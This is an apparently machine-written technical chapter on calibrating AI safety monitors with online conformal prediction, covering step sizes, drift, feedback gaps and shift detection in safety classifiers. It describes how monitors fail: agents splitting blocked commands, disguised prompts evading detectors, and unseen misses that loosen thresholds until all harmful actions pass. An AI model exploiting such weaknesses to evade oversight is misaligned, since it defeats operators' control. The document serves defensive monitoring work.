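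### Shrinking steps on independent data

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply this theory to conformal prediction. They prove that if the data are i.i.d., the step sizes meet the two requirements, and r is unique, the threshold converges almost surely to r. Their proof doesn't assume a positive slope at r. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, which excludes ties, the per-round error probability converges to alpha.

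Their rate also assumes that scores near r are not too sparse, meaning that the density of the scores stays above some positive number in an interval around r. With steps proportional to t^(-1/2-eps), for eps between 0 and 1/2, the expected squared distance to r is then at most a constant times t^(-1/2-eps). With eps = 0.1, the setting in their experiments, the typical distance shrinks like t^(-0.3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as many harmful actions. The constant depends on how dense the scores are near r. It is larger when the target is low, because r then sits in the thin lower tail of the harmful scores, where few outcomes carry information about it.

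For a constant step size of eta = 0.01, the earlier estimate put the typical gap between the miss probability and its 1% target at 0.7 percentage points. The gap is proportional to the square root of the step size, so under the same assumptions, steps of t^(-0.6) give a typical gap of about 0.44 points at the 10,000th harmful action and 0.11 points at the millionth. These steps drop below 0.01 after about 2,150 harmful actions, and from then on, if the data are stable, the typical gap is smaller than with the constant step.

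The threshold never settles with a constant step, because it almost surely keeps returning to both extremes. With eta = alpha = 0.01, 102 misses in a row would move it from its laxest value to its strictest, and about 10,100 catches in a row would move it back. Runs this long have a tiny but positive probability, so over infinite time they keep recurring. The argument doesn't apply to shrinking steps, because the later a run starts, the longer it has to be. At the millionth round, with steps of t^(-0.6), it would have to be about 40 times as long as with the constant step of 0.01.

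Shrinking steps weaken the guarantee for arbitrary traffic. The bound still holds, but the allowed gap between the average miss rate and its target after T rounds becomes (1 + eta_1)/(eta_T T). With steps of t^(-0.6), the average miss rate can differ from its target by up to 5 percentage points after 10,000 harmful actions and 0.8 points after a million. With a constant step of 0.01, the limits are 1 point and 0.01 points.

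Angelopoulos and colleagues compared a constant step of 0.05 with steps of t^(-0.6), at a target error rate of 10%. One data stream was electricity demand in New South Wales, which drifts, and the other was 45,000 shuffled ImageNet images. They estimated each round's true error probability on held-out data. On both streams, it stayed close to the target with shrinking steps and swung widely with the constant step. But the error rate over a moving window of 1,000 rounds looked better with the constant step. After a chance cluster of errors, the constant-step rule overcorrects to an extreme setting that makes further errors nearly impossible, which brings the window's average back down. A team that compared two monitors by their weekly miss rates could easily choose the more erratic one.

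### Why a tight average costs accuracy

Gui and colleagues proved a phase transition at beta = 1/2. When beta is larger than 1/2, keeping the average miss rate within a constant times T^(-beta) of the target makes the total disagreement with the ideal monitor grow like T^beta instead of √T.

The exponent follows from how much the ideal monitor's miss count varies by chance. With alpha = 0.01, that count typically differs from the target by about 0.1√n over n harmful actions, while the guarantee allows a difference of only about T^(1-beta), taking the constant as 1. Once the chance variation exceeds that allowance, the constrained monitor must deviate from the ideal one.

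With a million harmful actions and beta = 0.75, the allowance is about 32 misses, and the ideal monitor typically strays that far in about 100,000 actions. A million actions contain ten blocks of that length, and each forces roughly 32 departures, or about 320 in total. In general, block length is proportional to T^(2-2beta), so the number of blocks grows as T^(2beta-1). Each block forces about T^(1-beta) departures, so total departures grow as T^beta. With beta = 0.4, the allowance would be nearly 4,000 misses, while the ideal monitor strays by only about 100 in a million actions. The first block would not end within those million actions, so the guarantee would force almost no departures.

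Gui and colleagues' truncation method keeps a running count of excess misses and overrides a quantile of past scores only when necessary to keep that count within limits. If one more miss would break the upper limit, the monitor flags everything for that round. If one more catch would break the lower limit, it flags nothing. The quantile estimate still updates on every score, including those in overridden rounds. In simulations with 500 runs of 250,000 rounds each, at a target of 10%, they found that the overrides had almost no adverse effect at beta = 0.3 and grew at the predicted rate at beta = 0.7.

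Most of the constant-step rule's wobble comes from the way it moves the threshold, and very little comes from the guarantee. An ideal monitor could be given overrides at the constant-step rule's own limits, 101 misses either side of the target. By a standard calculation for a random walk between two barriers, those overrides would change only about 50 decisions per million harmful actions. The constant-step rule, with a typical gap of 0.7 percentage points, differs from the ideal on more than 5,000 per million. Shrinking steps also change more decisions than the guarantee requires. For steps proportional to t^(-(1-beta)), Gui and colleagues prove that the total disagreement grows like T^((1+beta)/2), which is faster than with truncation for every beta strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof assumes that the density of the scores is positive and bounded throughout the range.

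At the lower limit, the method deliberately lets a harmful action through to keep the average up, and a safety team would rightly object. The lower limit can be removed, because a tight cap on excess misses is enough on its own to avoid the penalty.

Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies the strictest such cap, under which the number of errors after t rounds may never exceed alpha times t. At a target of 1%, a monitor under this cap must catch all of the first 99 harmful actions, so it has to flag everything until then. Liu measures how much larger the prediction sets must be than those of an unconstrained forecaster with perfect knowledge of the distribution. For a monitor, the closest equivalent of this extra size is extra false alarms.

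Under regularity conditions on the tradeoff between errors and set size, the smallest possible total cost over T rounds depends on when someone adds it up:

- It grows like log T at a single date known in advance, because the forecaster can plan to use up its allowance of errors by then.
- It grows like T^(1/3) if the expected cost has to stay low at every date.
- It grows like √T if the date is the worst one in hindsight.

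The exponent 1/3 comes from balancing two sources of extra caution. A forecaster that keeps s errors in reserve has been too cautious so far by an amount proportional to s. Holding that reserve against bad luck adds about T/s^2 in extra caution over the whole run. The two amounts balance when s is about T^(1/3). Even the largest of the three totals, divided by T, approaches zero as T grows, so a hard cap on misses requires surprisingly little extra caution per round on stable data with full feedback.

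### Several places to settle

On fixed traffic the miss curve can only rise. Traffic that reacts to the monitor can bend it. If a monitor blocks an agent's dangerous command, the agent might split the command into three milder-looking ones that all pass, and then a stricter threshold turns one potential miss into three. Counting every action as a round, suppose that the reactions produce this curve:

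`m(tau) = 0.01 + 0.1 (tau - 0.2)(tau - 0.5)(tau - 0.8)`

With a target of 1%, the average update is zero at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its direction elsewhere depends on whether m is above or below the target:

| Threshold | Miss rate | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72% | up, toward 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.10% | down, toward 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.00% | none |
| 0.7 | 0.90% | up, toward 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.28% | down, toward 0.8 |

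Small disturbances die out at 0.2 and 0.8, which are stable points. At 0.5 they grow. The miss rate is 1% at all three, so neither the long-run average nor the per-round probability can tell an operator where the monitor has ended up. (Whether either stable point is safe is a separate matter, for a later section.)

In the classical theory, if the steps shrink and m is continuous, the threshold almost surely converges to one of the roots. Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth showed in 1980, for an equivalent problem about drawing colored balls from an urn, that the process has a positive probability of converging to any given stable root. So the same monitor, deployed twice on statistically identical traffic, could settle at 0.2 the first time and at 0.8 the second.

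Robin Pemantle proved in 1990 that the process has probability zero of converging to an unstable root, as long as the noise there keeps pushing in both directions. A monitor meets that condition, since misses and non-misses both occur at 0.5. Pemantle argued that, with step sizes of 1/t, the noise after round t can move the process about 1/√t away from the unstable root. At that distance, the outward pull has a fair chance of carrying the process away despite the remaining noise. This chance keeps recurring, so the process can't stay near the root forever.

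Knowing that the threshold can't stay at 0.5 forever may not help in practice, because the outward pull there is weak, with a slope of only 0.009. With steps of 1/t, the number of rounds must grow by a factor of more than 10^33 before this pull alone doubles a small distance from 0.5. With steps of t^(-0.6), the doubling takes fewer than 6,000 rounds.

An operator who prefers the stricter point can influence the outcome through the starting threshold and the early step sizes. Suppose the monitor starts at 0.2 with steps of 0.1 t^(-0.6). The squares of these steps have a small sum, so by a standard inequality for accumulated noise, the chance of ever crossing 0.5 is below 3%. With steps ten times larger, early luck matters far more, since the first miss alone would move the threshold by 0.99. However, small steps make recovery slow if 0.2 is a bad place to start.

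With a constant step size, the threshold never settles permanently. At eta = 0.01 it stays near one stable point for a long time, until a run of chance updates carries it past 0.5. The usual approximation gives roughly three million rounds between crossings. That is about three days at a million actions a day, but about eight years at 1,000 a day, long enough that the operator would reasonably conclude that the monitor had settled.

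Michel Benaïm and coauthors extended the theory in the 1990s by comparing the random path with a smooth one that follows the average update exactly. With a single threshold, the smooth path can only run to a root. With several thresholds that affect one another, it may circle forever, and the random path can follow it. This could happen with one monitor for code and one for chat, if tightening either drives attackers to the other. Shrinking the steps only slows the circling. Ruling it out takes a further argument, usually that some quantity decreases along every smooth path until the path comes to rest.

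### Correlated actions

Actions in real traffic are rarely independent of one another, and Angelopoulos and colleagues left dependent data to future work. *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization* (Areces, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) gives two theorems for dependent data. Which one applies depends on whether the right threshold varies with recent history.

Suppose a fifth of all harmful actions occur during attack campaigns. At a given threshold, the monitor misses 3% of harmful actions during campaigns and 0.5% at other times. The overall miss rate is 1%, so a single threshold retuned toward a 1% target can converge to the given threshold. Even then, the miss probability given the recent past keeps switching between 0.5% and 3%, and the operator is least protected during campaigns, when attacks are most intense.

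Areces and colleagues therefore replace the single threshold with a formula, for example a constant plus a weighted sum of the last few scores. After each outcome they adjust the weights by a small gradient step on the quantile loss, just as the original rule adjusts the threshold. If the correct threshold, given the past, is a linear function of those scores, the weights converge almost surely and the error probability given the past converges to alpha. The step sizes must meet the two requirements Robbins and Monro set in 1951, and the scores, given the past, must have a density near the correct threshold that is neither too low nor too high. A second version, which updates on batches of outcomes, has a finite-time convergence rate. It requires a single set of weights that is right at all times, but the data need not have a stable long-run distribution.

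If no setting of the weights is right, the guarantee is weaker and requires that the current state's influence on later data fade. The mixing time is the number of rounds before that influence becomes small. If it is finite, the weights converge to the best values available within the chosen formula, with a looser error bound for longer mixing times. The error probability approaches the value those weights give in each situation, which need not be alpha. In the example with campaigns, a single threshold would keep its error probabilities of 0.5% and 3%. A monitor whose attacks come in month-long campaigns also learns much more slowly than one would expect from its count of harmful actions, because thousands of outcomes from one campaign largely repeat the same evidence.

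The choice of step size again involves a trade-off. Areces and colleagues point out that as the steps approach 1/t, the convergence rate improves but the average bound for arbitrary sequences becomes vacuous. Nearly constant steps keep that bound informative but slow convergence.

Areces and colleagues' evidence for the method comes from forecasting. Across more than 15 datasets, the improvement over simpler rules grew with the strength of the correlation between successive errors. They also registered a test on electricity demand in Texas before the data existed, and report prediction sets more than 10% smaller than those of the baselines and significant results on all 78 registered hypotheses. Electricity demand has daily rhythms that a linear formula captures well, but attack campaigns may have no such rhythm. An operator could test the formula on attacks with little effort by fitting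 it to old logs and checking whether the miss rate during past campaigns comes down to the target.

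## When the right threshold keeps moving

The right threshold is the one at which the miss probability equals alpha, and the monitor's threshold can settle only if the right one stays fixed. Under gradual drift, the right threshold moves a little in every round, for example as users pick up new slang. A sudden shift moves it once by a large amount, as when the operator replaces the monitored model. Recurring change moves it back and forth between a few values, as when office staff use a system by day and hobbyists use it by night. A step size that suits one kind of change can be badly wrong for another.

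### Lag and noise under gradual drift

As before, a round is one harmful action. Suppose the right threshold r falls by v per round because harmful actions are slowly coming to look more innocent. Let f be the density of harmful scores near r, so that moving the threshold by a small amount x changes the miss probability by f times x. When the monitor's threshold is a distance d above r, the next action has a miss probability of alpha + f d, and the update lowers the threshold by eta f d on average. The distance stops growing once this correction equals v, which leaves a steady lag:

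`lag = v / (eta f)`

Chance adds a second error. Each outcome moves the threshold randomly, with variance eta^2 alpha (1 - alpha), and the pull toward r removes a share of about 2 eta f of the variance that has built up. The two balance at:

`noise variance = eta alpha (1 - alpha) / (2f)`

A larger step shortens the lag but increases the noise. The squared lag plus the noise variance is the mean squared error, and it is smallest at:

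`eta = (4 v^2 / (f alpha (1 - alpha)))^(1/3)`

Take alpha = 0.01, f = 1 and v = 0.00001. If a system handles a million actions a day and a thousand of them are harmful, this drift is 0.01 a day, enough to carry the right threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 in a month. The best step size is about 0.0034:

| Step size | Lag | Typical noise | Typical error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0200 | 0.0016 | 0.0201 |
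| 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.0022 | 0.0102 |
| 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0070 | 0.0071 |

Since f = 1, a threshold error of 0.005 shifts the miss probability by half a percentage point, which is half the target rate. No constant step gives a smaller error at this drift speed. The smallest achievable error is proportional to the cube root of v, so halving it would require the drift to be eight times slower.

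The noise averages out over time, but the lag doesn't. At the best step size, the monitor misses about 1.29% of harmful actions for as long as the drift continues. This doesn't violate the long-run average bound, because the right threshold can't fall forever. At this speed, it would cross its whole range, from 1 to 0, in 100,000 rounds.

If the right threshold rises instead, the monitor's threshold lags below it, making the monitor too strict and causing extra false alarms. The monitor's threshold can also rise by at most eta times alpha per round. With a step of 0.0005, this limit is 0.000005, half the speed of the drift, so the gap keeps growing.

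Shrinking steps make the threshold settle on stable data, but they follow drift too slowly. Steps of t^(-0.6) shrink to 0.00025 after a million rounds. If the same downward drift begins then, the lag grows to about 0.04 over roughly 12,000 rounds, and the miss probability rises from 1% to about 5%.

### Jumps and cycles

If the right threshold drops suddenly from 0.6 to 0.3 and the monitor follows it down, summing the updates shows that the number of misses beyond the target is 0.3/eta, whatever the distribution of the scores. That is 30 extra misses with a step of 0.01, 88 with a step of 0.0034, and about 1,200 with the shrinking steps after a million rounds. If the score density is 1 throughout, the threshold comes within 0.005 of its new value after about 410, 1,200 and 16,000 harmful actions in the three cases.

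If the right threshold changes repeatedly, the monitor's threshold may never catch up. Suppose the right threshold is 0.5 by day and 0.4 by night, each period has 100 harmful actions, and the density is again 1. With a step of 0.0034, the monitor's threshold barely moves within a period and hovers around 0.41. The monitor then misses 2% of harmful actions at night and none by day, when it is needlessly strict, so it misses exactly 1% on average.

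A larger step would follow the cycle more closely but add noise. It is better to keep one threshold for the day and another for the night, and to update each only during its own hours. The data for each threshold are then stable, so the convergence theorems for stable data apply. But the operator has to know which conditions recur and recognize them when they return.

### What no method can avoid

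Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, studied how much of this loss is avoidable. They measure how much an environment changes by its variation budget V, the sum of the largest changes in the loss function from each round to the next. For a monitor, the loss of a threshold would be its expected quantile loss. They measure regret against an oracle that picks the best setting in every round, a harder standard than the best fixed threshold. In one of their examples, the loss of a setting x changes from x^2 to x^2 - 2x halfway through, and even the best fixed setting does worse than the oracle by an average of 1/4 per round.

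If V grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, so does the worst-case regret of every method. A cycle that repeats forever makes V grow at this rate, and the pair of day and night thresholds avoids this regret only because the operator knows the pattern. If V grows more slowly than T, regret per round can go to zero. But no method that learns from noisy slopes, such as those a miss indicator provides, can guarantee a total regret below a constant times V^(1/3) T^(2/3). This lower bound drops to a constant times √(VT) when every cost function curves upward by at least a fixed amount. The quantile loss meets that condition only if harmful scores aren't too sparse.

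To prove the bound, Besbes and colleagues divide time into blocks and toss a coin at the start of each to choose between two nearly flat cost functions. The two are so similar that the data from one block aren't enough to distinguish them reliably.

The same reasoning applies to miss rates. Distinguishing a miss probability of 1% from one that is higher by delta takes roughly alpha (1 - alpha)/delta^2 harmful actions. For a delta of 0.46 percentage points, that is about 470, and at v = 0.00001 the right threshold moves by another 0.0047 in the meantime. The error of about half a point in the table above is therefore mostly due to a lack of information, and a better update rule couldn't remove much of it if the drift might change direction at any time. Drift at a constant speed is easier to handle, since a rule could estimate the speed and correct for the lag.

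Liang and colleagues prove lower bounds on their own measure, training-conditional regret, which is the sum of the expected per-round gaps between p_t and alpha. It is called training-conditional because each p_t is conditional on the data that set the threshold. With N sudden shifts, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times √((N + 1)T). With gradual drift, it is at least a constant times √T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where K is the sum, over consecutive rounds, of the largest change in the share of harmful actions that score below any given value. Both bounds hold even for methods that use every past score, which provides more information than the miss indicator.

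Under steady drift, the constant-step rule with the best step size already matches the exponents for gradual drift, but choosing that step size requires v, which the operator does not know. Besbes and colleagues prove that a constant step proportional to (V/T)^(1/3) achieves the best rate for general convex losses, but V must be known in advance. This step is larger than the one calculated above because it allows for the worst possible use of the budget V, including jumps. A wrong guess for V can weaken the guarantee substantially. In one of their examples, for a related problem with a different kind of feedback, a method tuned for a constant V is used when V grows like T^(1/4). Its guarantee weakens from T^(3/4) to T^(11/12), a factor of ten over a million rounds.

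The timing of the change matters as well as its total. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) generalizes these bounds with a measure that gives less weight to change confined to short periods. A deployment that changes only during a few product launches may therefore be easier to track than its total change suggests.

### Resetting the step size

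Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest letting the steps shrink while the data look stable and going back to a large step when they seem to have shifted. They prove a long-run average bound for any sequence of positive step sizes, on any data. After T rounds, the average miss rate is within this distance of alpha:

`(1 + largest step) D / T`

where `D = 1/eta_1 + |1/eta_2 - 1/eta_1| + ... + |1/eta_T - 1/eta_{T-1}|`.

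The proof adds up the updates as in the constant-step case, but the intermediate thresholds no longer cancel completely. Each change in 1/eta leaves a difference between two thresholds, and this difference is at most 1 plus the largest step.

If the steps only shrink, D is 1/eta_T. If the step size is reset upward N times, D is at most (2N + 1) divided by the smallest step. (Angelopoulos and colleagues write 2N, which would make the bound zero for a run without resets.) Resets weaken the bound because the threshold can climb in a few quiet rounds while the steps are large, then take many misses to come back down once they are small.

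Suppose the steps follow t^(-0.6) and restart at 1 after every reset. Over a million harmful actions, the bound is 0.8 percentage points with no resets, 3.8 points with nine evenly spaced resets and 10 points with 99. If the operator resets every 10,000 rounds forever, the bound never gets below about 10 points. With resets, the average still converges only if the resets become rarer as the deployment goes on and the steps don't shrink too fast between them.

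The theorem doesn't bound the time to recover from a shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues address recovery with experiments, using a rule that resets the step size after 10 errors in a row or 30 correct predictions in a row. On about 3,000 forecasting series with a target error rate of 10%, the average squared error of the threshold, relative to the variance of the scores, was 1.97 with resets, 2.37 with shrinking steps alone, and 2.92 with a fixed step. However, the error rate with resets was 11.5%, while the other two methods came within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

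That rule resets often even when nothing has changed. At a steady error rate of 10%, a run of 30 correct predictions occurs about every 226 rounds. At a monitor's target miss rate of 1%, a run of 30 catches would occur about every 35 harmful actions, so the steps would never get small. A run of about 315 catches would be as unusual at 1% as a run of 30 is at 10%.

### Running several step sizes at once

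An operator who doesn't know the speed of the drift can run several copies of the update rule side by side, each with its own step size and threshold, as Gibbs and Candès (2023) do in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. Their experiments use eight copies, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. The threshold in use is the weighted average of the copies' thresholds. After each round, the method cuts the weight of each copy according to its quantile loss, then takes a small share of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all the copies. This keeps any copy's weight from shrinking to almost nothing, so a copy that did badly for months can regain its influence soon after a shift. A monitor can calculate all eight losses whenever it learns the score of a harmful action, including one it flagged.

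Their main theorem compares this method with any moving sequence of thresholds over any stretch of n rounds. The method's average expected loss exceeds the sequence's by at most a term of order √(log n / n) plus a term of order √(P/n), where P is the total distance the sequence moves. If scores are dense enough everywhere, this bound also limits the method's average squared distance from the right threshold. The operator doesn't need to know P, and the data can be arbitrary.

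But the constants are too large for the theorem to certify a monitor. The theorem requires the largest candidate step to be slightly above 1, about eight times the largest one in the experiments. The second term is then at least 16/√n, even if the right threshold never moves. That term cannot fall below 0.0099, the average loss of the useless monitor that ignores the scores, until there have been about 2.6 million harmful actions.

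The method also weakens the single-step rule's guarantee that the long-run average reaches alpha. Gibbs and Candès prove that the average still reaches alpha if two settings shrink to zero, namely how sharply the weights react to losses and how much weight the method spreads evenly. They advise against this because old data would then dominate and the method would respond slowly to a new shift. With the constant settings they recommend, the average can stay off target permanently, although they found the bias too small to matter in practice.

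The experimental evidence is mixed. Gibbs and Candès simulated a stream with small jumps, then large ones, then small ones again. Their method adjusted its step size each time, while a competitor that weighs all past losses about equally was slow to increase its step and never reduced it in the final stretch. On stable data, their method did slightly worse than that competitor. It also had the largest squared error, 5.44, of the four methods that Angelopoulos and colleagues compared on 3,000 series. An operator choosing between resets and parallel step sizes would benefit from replaying old logs through both.

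### Restarting on evidence of drift

Liang and colleagues prove a lower bound on training-conditional regret and give an algorithm, DriftOCP, that nearly matches it. DriftOCP holds the threshold fixed for a block of rounds instead of adjusting it after every outcome, then sets a new one at the appropriate quantile of the scores from that block. The blocks last 3, 9, 27 rounds and so on, so the estimate improves as long as the data stay stable.

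During each block, the algorithm checks every stretch that ends at the current round. If the number of misses in a stretch differs from what alpha implies by a large amount relative to the square root of the stretch's length, the algorithm goes back to a block of three. It checks many starting points because a drift that swings back and forth can cancel out over the whole block.

Liang and colleagues prove that the total gap stays within a logarithmic factor of the floor, for both sudden shifts and gradual drift, without advance knowledge of either. This guarantee is much stronger than a long-run average bound and holds at finite times, but it also requires stronger assumptions. The rounds must be independent of one another, so the result doesn't cover attack campaigns or opponents who react to the monitor, and the scoring model must be trained on separate data.

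The proof also sets a very high limit for declaring drift. With alpha = 0.01, in a block that starts around round 10,000, a restart would take more than 6,000 misses, even if they were consecutive. No safety team could accept that, so a usable monitor would need a far lower limit, which the theorem as stated doesn't cover.

A second version of the algorithm lets the scoring model keep training on the stream. Its guarantee has a similar form but requires that replacing one of m training examples change any prediction by at most a constant divided by m. Liang and colleagues verify this condition for several standard statistical procedures, such as strongly convex optimization, but an operator retraining a large neural network would have no easy way to check it.

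Retraining adds further lag because old harmful actions still carry scores from the old model. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all past errors with the current model whenever new data arrive. They leave each example out of the model that scores it, so the model hasn't seen the answer. For kernel ridge regression, a shortcut reduces the work per round from order n^4 to order n^2, where n is the number of stored examples. In their experiments, the prediction intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. They aim to shorten the recovery time, the number of rounds until the error probability returns to its target after a shift, but they prove only that the long-run average converges. A monitoring team could similarly rescore its archive of harmful actions after each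 retraining, provided it keeps those actions out of the training data.

### Detecting shifts in deployed safety classifiers

All of these remedies use outcome feedback, which may arrive days late. A monitor's scores are available immediately, so an operator might watch them for signs of a shift instead. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers: two large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and two smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation.

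Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds, including paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish and public jailbreak prompts. The 800 test cells covered 20 random seeds and two window sizes. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen sample from the start of the stream. It raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, exceeded a limit set on 50 streams without a shift.

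The detector succeeded in 694 of the 800 cells (86.8%), where success meant an alarm after the shift and no alarm on a paired stream without a shift. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the failures were all alarms that came too early or on the paired stream. With the window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. It ranged from 23.5 for DeBERTa on jailbreak prompts to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish, so a delay measured on one classifier doesn't reliably predict the delay on another.

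These numbers are less reassuring for a monitor than they look, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so even a classifier that was working perfectly would have set off the alarm. Leong states that the test measures a change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. The dangerous case for a monitor is when harmful actions begin to score low and blend in with harmless traffic. When the new prompts were ones an attack had successfully disguised from DeBERTa, the detector run on DeBERTa's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs.

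Detecting a shift from scores is even harder when harm is rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, even a complete change in the scores of harmful actions affects only 0.1% of the traffic. In a simulation where a constant share of prompts was shifted, the detector needed that share to be 20% to succeed at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to detect the shift.

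After an alarm, Leong's system tried to correct its calibration without new labels. It trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text inside the model. It then gave more weight to the calibration examples that resembled the new prompts. For three of the four safety classifiers, this failed without any warning. The embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the simple classifier separated old from new perfectly and gave every calibration example the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no correction. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, stood at its maximum of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

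Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped on the jailbreak prompts, the only shift on which Leong tested it. With compression, the system's set of possible labels contained the true label in 88.5% of cases for Llama Guard, up from 55.5%, and in 89.5% for ShieldGemma, up from 69%. The target was 90%.

Most of the system had no applicable guarantee:

| Component | Guarantee | Leong's measurements |
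|---|---|---|
| Comparison of recent scores with a frozen sample | None. The alarm limit comes from simulated quiet streams | 86.8% detection, with false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of quiet streams |
| Calibration without reweighting | Valid if old and new data are exchangeable, which a shift rules out | Coverage fell by up to 72.5 percentage points |
| Calibration with reweighting | None as implemented | Recovered at most 10 points for three of the four classifiers |
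| Betting test, a kind of anytime-valid test | Limits false alarms over any length of time if the average score on normal traffic is known exactly | False alarms on 1.0% to 4.5% of simulated streams when 500 scores supplied that average |

False-alarm rates also depend on what counts as normal traffic. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, and ran the detector for DeBERTa on them. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm limit on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%, so an operator should calibrate a detector on a sample of the deployment's own traffic.

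Even the lower false-alarm rates are too high if alarms trigger resets. The quiet streams were 500 prompts long, so false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of them amount to roughly one per 5,000 to 25,000 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the monitor would reset after every 5 to 25 harmful actions, and steps of t^(-0.6) would rarely fall much below 0.14.

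## When the monitor's decisions hide its own mistakes

Nearly every method so far relies on the operator finding out which rounds were misses. But reviewers mostly see flagged actions, and misses occur only among unflagged ones. A laxer threshold also sends fewer actions to reviewers, so the operator has the least evidence when the monitor is performing worst.

### What the operator finds out

| Feedback | What the operator learns | Example |
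|---|---|---|
| Full | Whether each action was harmful | Reviewers check all traffic |
| Error only | Whether each round was a miss, but not whether flagged actions were harmful | The system blocks flagged actions unread, and every miss comes to light |
| Random | The outcomes of a random share of rounds | Auditors draw lots |
| Flagged only | Whether flagged actions were harmful, and nothing about the rest | Reviewers see only the alarms |

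The update rule can run on error-only feedback, because e_t is the only outcome it uses. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, distinguish this from score feedback, which also gives the score of the true answer. Methods that run several step sizes side by side need the score. The method in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) does not need the score. It chooses from a finite list of thresholds, and the learner sees only whether the chosen threshold succeeded and its cost.

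Theorists call flagged-only feedback "apple tasting". According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the name comes from a toy problem about a packaging plant, where a learner judges apples by their looks and finds out the quality only of those it tastes. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter. Users notice spam in their inbox but rarely open the spam folder, so the filter's false alarms stay hidden. For a safety monitor it is the misses that stay hidden. (Deliberately false feedback, the subject of *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026), and partial feedback against an adversary, the subject of *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), come up in the next section.)

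A monitor that learns only from the actions it flags can miss a growing share of harmful actions. Suppose an operator with a 1% target miss rate recalibrates every week, setting the threshold at the 0.01-quantile of the scores of harmful actions that reviewers confirmed that week. All of those actions scored at or above the current threshold, so the new threshold can only be higher, and it lets through another 1% of the harmful actions the old one caught. A monitor that began by catching everything misses 41% of harmful actions after 52 recalibrations, yet its review records contain no misses.

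Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, prevent this kind of loop in a milder setting. In one of their examples, a search tool shows a set of candidate documents, and the user either picks the right one or reports that it isn't there. The tool therefore sees the right document's score only when that document is in the set. Their threshold works like tau, since a document enters the set only if it scores high enough. The algorithm does the following:

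- It starts at the strictest setting.
- When the true answer is hidden, it records the current threshold in place of the missing score. This is harmless as long as the threshold is still below the right one, because the algorithm needs to know only how many scores lie below the right threshold, not where they lie.
- It raises the threshold only while the estimated error rate plus a safety margin stays within the target, and it never lowers the threshold again.

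For i.i.d. data, Ge and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 - 2/T the threshold is at least as strict as the right one in all T rounds, and that regret grows only slightly faster than √T. They tested the algorithm on image classification, document retrieval and auction prices, with a 10% error target. It met the target in all three, while adaptive conformal inference, updated only on observed labels, missed it in all three.

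When the target is low, the safety margin makes the monitor flag everything for a long time. The margin after t rounds is √(log T / t), where T is the planned number of rounds, and the threshold can't leave its strictest setting until the margin drops below the target. With a 1% target and a planned run of a million harmful actions, the monitor flags everything until it has seen about 138,000 harmful actions.

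The algorithm also depends on the user reporting each failed search, but a harmful action that passes unnoticed produces no report. An operator without reports could still use the opening phase, when the monitor flags everything and reviewers see every harmful action, and then set the threshold permanently. Ge and colleagues tried this with a safety margin and found very high regret because the threshold stayed too cautious.

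### The true miss rate when most misses go undiscovered

Let d be the share of misses that anyone discovers, and let m(tau) again be the true miss rate at threshold tau. The recorded miss rate is then d times m(tau). The update rule brings the recorded rate to alpha, so the threshold settles where:

`d m(tau) = alpha, which means m(tau) = alpha / d`

The convergence theorems still hold, but only for the recorded miss rate. If the operator discovers 5% of misses and alpha is 1%, the recorded rate converges to 1% and the true rate to 20%.

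That calculation assumes that a true rate of 20% is possible. When every action counts as a round, the miss rate can't exceed the share of actions that are harmful. Suppose that share is 2%:

| Share of misses discovered | Recorded rate if the monitor flags nothing | True misses per action in the long run | Share of harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 1.00% | 50% |
| 75% | 1.5% | 1.33% | 67% |
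| 60% | 1.2% | 1.67% | 83% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 2.00% | 100% |

Once the discovered share falls below 50%, even a monitor that flags nothing has a recorded miss rate below its target, so the rule keeps loosening the threshold. In the last row, the threshold passes 1 as quickly as in the earlier example where one action in a thousand was harmful, because the recorded rate is the same. From then on, all harmful actions get through, but the recorded miss rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the target.

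Updating only on actions known to be harmful stops the threshold from running away, but it doesn't correct the bias. Reviewers confirm every harmful action that the monitor flags, while only a share d of the misses enters the count. The threshold settles where misses make up a share alpha of the known harmful actions, and the true share missed is then:

`m = alpha / (alpha + d (1 - alpha))`

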